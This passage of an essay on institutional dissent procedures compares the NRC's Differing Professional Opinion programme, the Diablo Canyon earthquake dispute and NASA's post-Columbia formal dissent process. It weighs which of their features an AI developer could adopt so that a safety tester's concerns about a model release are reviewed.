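The panel could only advise. The head of the office or region that had produced the disputed document made the decision, and might have approved the position in the first place. That person had to give reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to follow them. Employees, but not contractors, then had 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The agency aimed to decide appeals within 77 business days. It kept the file for 30 years and published it if the filer asked and management agreed.

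The tester in the earlier example could have filed both findings under these rules, which set no minimum number of deaths and list no weapons. The panel would have had to consider whether 1 in 200 was plausible and whether the release was a mistake. By comparison, OpenAI's review of safety concerns mainly checks whether the right people have enough information. However, the NRC expected filers to carry out the final decision even if they still disagreed, so the tester might have had to help with the launch.

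### Protections for nuclear plant workers

The Differing Professional Opinion programme is open only to staff and contractors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Workers at nuclear plants can take a safety concern to their employer or to the NRC. The Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers to retaliate, and workers who suffer retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor. The Act's main protections cover actions concerning alleged violations of nuclear safety law, but a catch-all clause protects other actions that serve the law's purposes.

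The NRC can also investigate the employer. In 2026 it sent a "chilling effect letter" to Holtec, a nuclear company, after an inspection found a chilled work environment, meaning one where staff reasonably believe that managers will suppress or punish concerns (NRC, 2026). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), NRC investigations of alleged retaliation rose in the 2025 financial year but stayed well below their pre-pandemic level. The lower number could mean that companies retaliated less or that fewer workers dared to complain.

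The tester is more like a plant worker than an NRC employee, because the tester works for the company that profits from the release. An AI developer could still copy the NRC's internal dissent procedure, but its staff would have no outside regulator like the NRC to call if the company ignored the result.

### The Diablo Canyon earthquake dispute

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. In 2011 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported new research on the local geology. In his *Differing Professional Opinion* to the NRC, Peck pointed out that, by the company's own calculations, three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the earthquake assumed in the plant's design for safe shutdown.

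According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, Peck also tried the non-concurrence procedure, and he filed a Differing Professional Opinion in July 2013. The NRC's staff had concluded that the most recently discovered fault, the Shoreline, would cause shaking no worse than engineers had already evaluated for a larger fault nearby. Peck replied that this earlier evaluation did not satisfy the plant's licence, and that the reactors were therefore operating outside its terms.

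The NRC's dissent programme does not require a breach, but its best-known case was largely about one. In a summary printed in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck identified no immediate or significant safety problem, but warned that operating outside the design limits erodes safety margins. A procedure that accepted only reports of grave danger would probably have rejected his dissent, but the NRC gave it a full review.

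The review panel ruled against Peck, according to New Times, a local newspaper. The executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014, almost 14 months after the filing. The reactors kept running throughout. In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), Friends of the Earth accused the agency of suppressing the report for more than a year. Peck had asked for publication, but the public learned of the dissent only when the Associated Press revealed it in August 2014. Emails released by the NRC (2014) show staff hurrying on September 10 to make the file and the final decision available.

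People who had examined Peck's technical argument answered him, and outsiders could eventually read both sides. But the outcome does not establish who was right. A decade without a large earthquake would be weak evidence on that question, just as a year without an attack would be weak evidence about finding A.

Panels sometimes agree with part of a dissent. In NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), a panel considered an employee's criticisms of an inspection at a Washington State plant that had made mistakes in packaging and shipping radioactive waste. The panel agreed with some of the criticisms and wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting one of the plant's reviews.

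### NASA's formal dissent and technical authority

NASA's procedure grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing. Some engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but managers did not try to get them. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

The board that investigated the accident found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. A tester who must prove that 1 in 200 is correct before anyone delays a release faces a similar burden. The board also recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme, which had to manage costs and a schedule. NASA (2013) traces both its separate technical authority and its protection of dissent to the board's work.

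NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that someone judges "is not in the best interests of NASA". The matter must also be important enough to need a timely decision from higher management. The definition does not mention rules or violations. NASA called the procedure "Dissenting Opinion" until August 2020, when it renamed and updated it.

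NASA has two chains of command, both reporting to its head, the Administrator. Programme managers in one chain are responsible for cost, schedule and completing the mission. Technical authorities in the other, who specialise in engineering, safety or health, check the programme's work so that nobody has to review their own. A dispute normally proceeds as follows.

1. The people who disagree write down the facts they share, their positions and what each side recommends.
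2. The document goes to the next manager up in both chains.
3. If that does not settle the matter, it rises another level, and can eventually reach the Administrator.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* notes that preparing the case this way helps the next level of management decide efficiently, even if the two sides still disagree. This approach would suit finding A well. A manager and the tester might find that they agree on the test results and disagree only about how many people would attempt an attack. That question would be much easier for an executive to settle than whether the model is safe.

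According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a programme must follow technical authorities' direction about the requirements they have set, though its managers can ask for a higher-level review. Safety officials have separate powers to suspend work. But the binding direction concerns established requirements, so an engineer who thinks a mission is dangerous even though it meets every requirement still has to persuade somebody through the dissent process.

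The two chains also meet at the top, so an Administrator under pressure to launch can reject a dissent. A chief executive under pressure to release a model can do the same. A developer could avoid part of this problem by having a board committee make the final decision.

### How often dissent changes a decision

The NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a July report to Congress, reports that staff had filed 63 opinions through the agency's programme since 2008, or fewer than four a year. Staff appealed 25 of the decisions, and one appeal changed the outcome.

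A success rate of 1 in 25 could mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, or that the executive director was reluctant to overrule senior colleagues. In its case against appeals, the NRC did not say how often the first decision had favored the filer, so the figures do not show how many of the 63 succeeded. They also do not show whether officials decided more carefully because they knew someone could appeal.

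Filers who answered an earlier survey were mostly positive about the process. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 past filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said they had been understood and treated fairly, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the survey left out anyone who had quit or been forced out after filing, the people most likely to report retaliation. It also left out employees who had been too worried to file.

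The agency's own review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), looked at some of those missing people. It collected more than 400 criticisms of the two dissent procedures from staff, managers and outsiders. Filers mostly complained that the procedures were ineffective, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained that they were inefficient. Employees seemed less willing to file when they expected a bad experience, and a main reason they expected one was that they believed filing would achieve nothing.

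Harrison also warned against judging the programme by the number of cases, because that number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The review compared the NRC with NASA and three other organisations, and found that NASA had no performance measure for its dissent process except questions in its safety culture surveys. The process may work well, but there is no published success rate to compare with the NRC's.

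A better test would be to remove the outcomes from a sample of closed cases and ask independent engineers to decide them again. If they sided with the filer in 2 cases out of 50, the low success rate would look reasonable, but 20 would suggest that the agency was rejecting good arguments. The test would still miss warnings that people never filed.

### A faster process without appeals

The usual objection to copying these procedures is that AI companies release models too quickly for them. Under the old targets, an NRC case with an appeal could take 227 business days (135 + 15 + 77), or more than ten months. A developer might release several models in that time.

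The NRC has since decided that its process was too slow. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target time for a Differing Professional Opinion fell in March from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. In two trials of the companion procedure for draft documents, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. Reviewers now work on cases full-time instead of fitting them around other duties.

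A three-week review is short enough to fit before many AI releases. If a developer received four formal dissents a year, about as many as the NRC, and assigned three experts to each for 15 working days, the reviews would take 180 working days in total (4 × 3 × 15), less than one person works in a year. This would be one of the cheaper ways to run an AI developer more like a nuclear power plant, as David Robinson wanted.

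The NRC saves time partly by sorting cases by significance first. In the plan it described to Congress, it closes low-significance issues without further action, reviews medium-significance ones, and transfers high-significance ones to other procedures. The executive director, Mike King, told Nuclear News that the agency did not want to spend years on an issue "if it's not that important", and that reviews would be just as thorough. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also argued for faster reviews scaled to safety significance.

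Dissent is often about how significant a problem is, which complicates the sensible practice of spending less time on smaller problems. For finding A, the expected number of deaths is 1 if the tester's estimate is right and 0.01 if an executive's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is right. Whoever sorts the cases would have to choose one of these figures, or something in between, before any panel had looked at the evidence.

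An appeal could correct a mistake at that stage, but the NRC told Congress that the new process eliminates appeals because they had changed so little. Harrison's review, too, had recommended handling minor cases more quickly, but it would have kept the right to appeal. Whether one changed outcome justified 25 appeals depends on what changed. If each appeal took 50 days of staff time (a hypothetical figure), all 25 would take 1,250 days, which is a lot of time for correcting a footnote but very little for preventing a reactor accident.

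An AI developer could limit the burden of appeals by allowing them only for concerns about severe harms and giving the board committee a week to decide. It would also have to hold the release during the review.

### What an AI developer could copy

| Feature | Could a developer adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| A written answer with reasons | Yes |
| Reviewers outside the chain of command | Yes, with outside experts if too few of its own staff are independent of the release |
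| An appeal | Yes, ideally to a board committee |
| A lasting record | Yes, but the company would control who could read it |
| A separate technical authority | Yes, but it may still answer to the chief executive |
| Agreed engineering standards | No, the industry or a regulator would have to develop them |
| Enforcement by a regulator | No |
| The legal protections of public employees | No, though a contract could provide some of them |

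The written answer may be the most useful feature for the effort it takes. An executive who has to explain in writing why 1 in 20,000 is a better estimate than 1 in 200 may find that nobody has a good reason. If the company later finds that attackers are using the model, it can check the file to see which assumption was wrong. Executives may write less frankly if they expect a court to read the file, but even a cautious explanation is more useful to the tester than none.

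Nuclear engineers also have more shared reference points for judging a disagreement. The NRC uses computer models of the risks at individual plants, which the Idaho National Laboratory builds and maintains. Peck could compare the predicted shaking with a figure in the plant's design. Experts can dispute such models and figures, but they start from the same ones. A panel reviewing finding A would have no agreed model of how often people attempt biological attacks, and no accepted maximum risk for releasing an AI system. It could still find errors in the tester's reasoning, but two competent panels might reach different conclusions.

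Federal law already protects most civil servants who warn of a substantial and specific danger. NRC staff can also go to Congress or the Inspector General, a federal office that handles whistleblower complaints, whether or not they have filed a dissent. A private company could offer similar protection by promising in its employment contracts not to retaliate and naming an arbitrator to hear complaints. Without such a promise, an employee in a state with no suitable statute might be fired even if the company accepts their technical objection.

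A regulator is not a complete safeguard either. *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed a Democratic NRC commissioner, replaced the chair and required White House review of all the agency's draft rules. Staff can still dissent, but the officials who respond may be less free to agree with them. The NRC also removed its own appeal stage, much as an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework.

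Secrecy is a more serious objection for AI developers than speed, since the files could contain hazardous details or trade secrets. The NRC has a similar problem with security plans and commercial information, so it redacts files or keeps them internal. The NRC wrote in 2014 that it was the only agency, among those with similar processes it had examined, to publish summaries of its decisions. A developer could publish similar summaries, giving the general subject of each dissent, the outcome and the time taken, and let an outside evaluator read the full files.

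People outside the original dispute may also want to see those files. In a letter of September 18, 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every dissent its staff had filed about the agency's current overhaul of its rules, along with management's responses. They gave the agency 15 days to reply. An AI developer that kept no such files would have nothing to send if Congress made a similar request.
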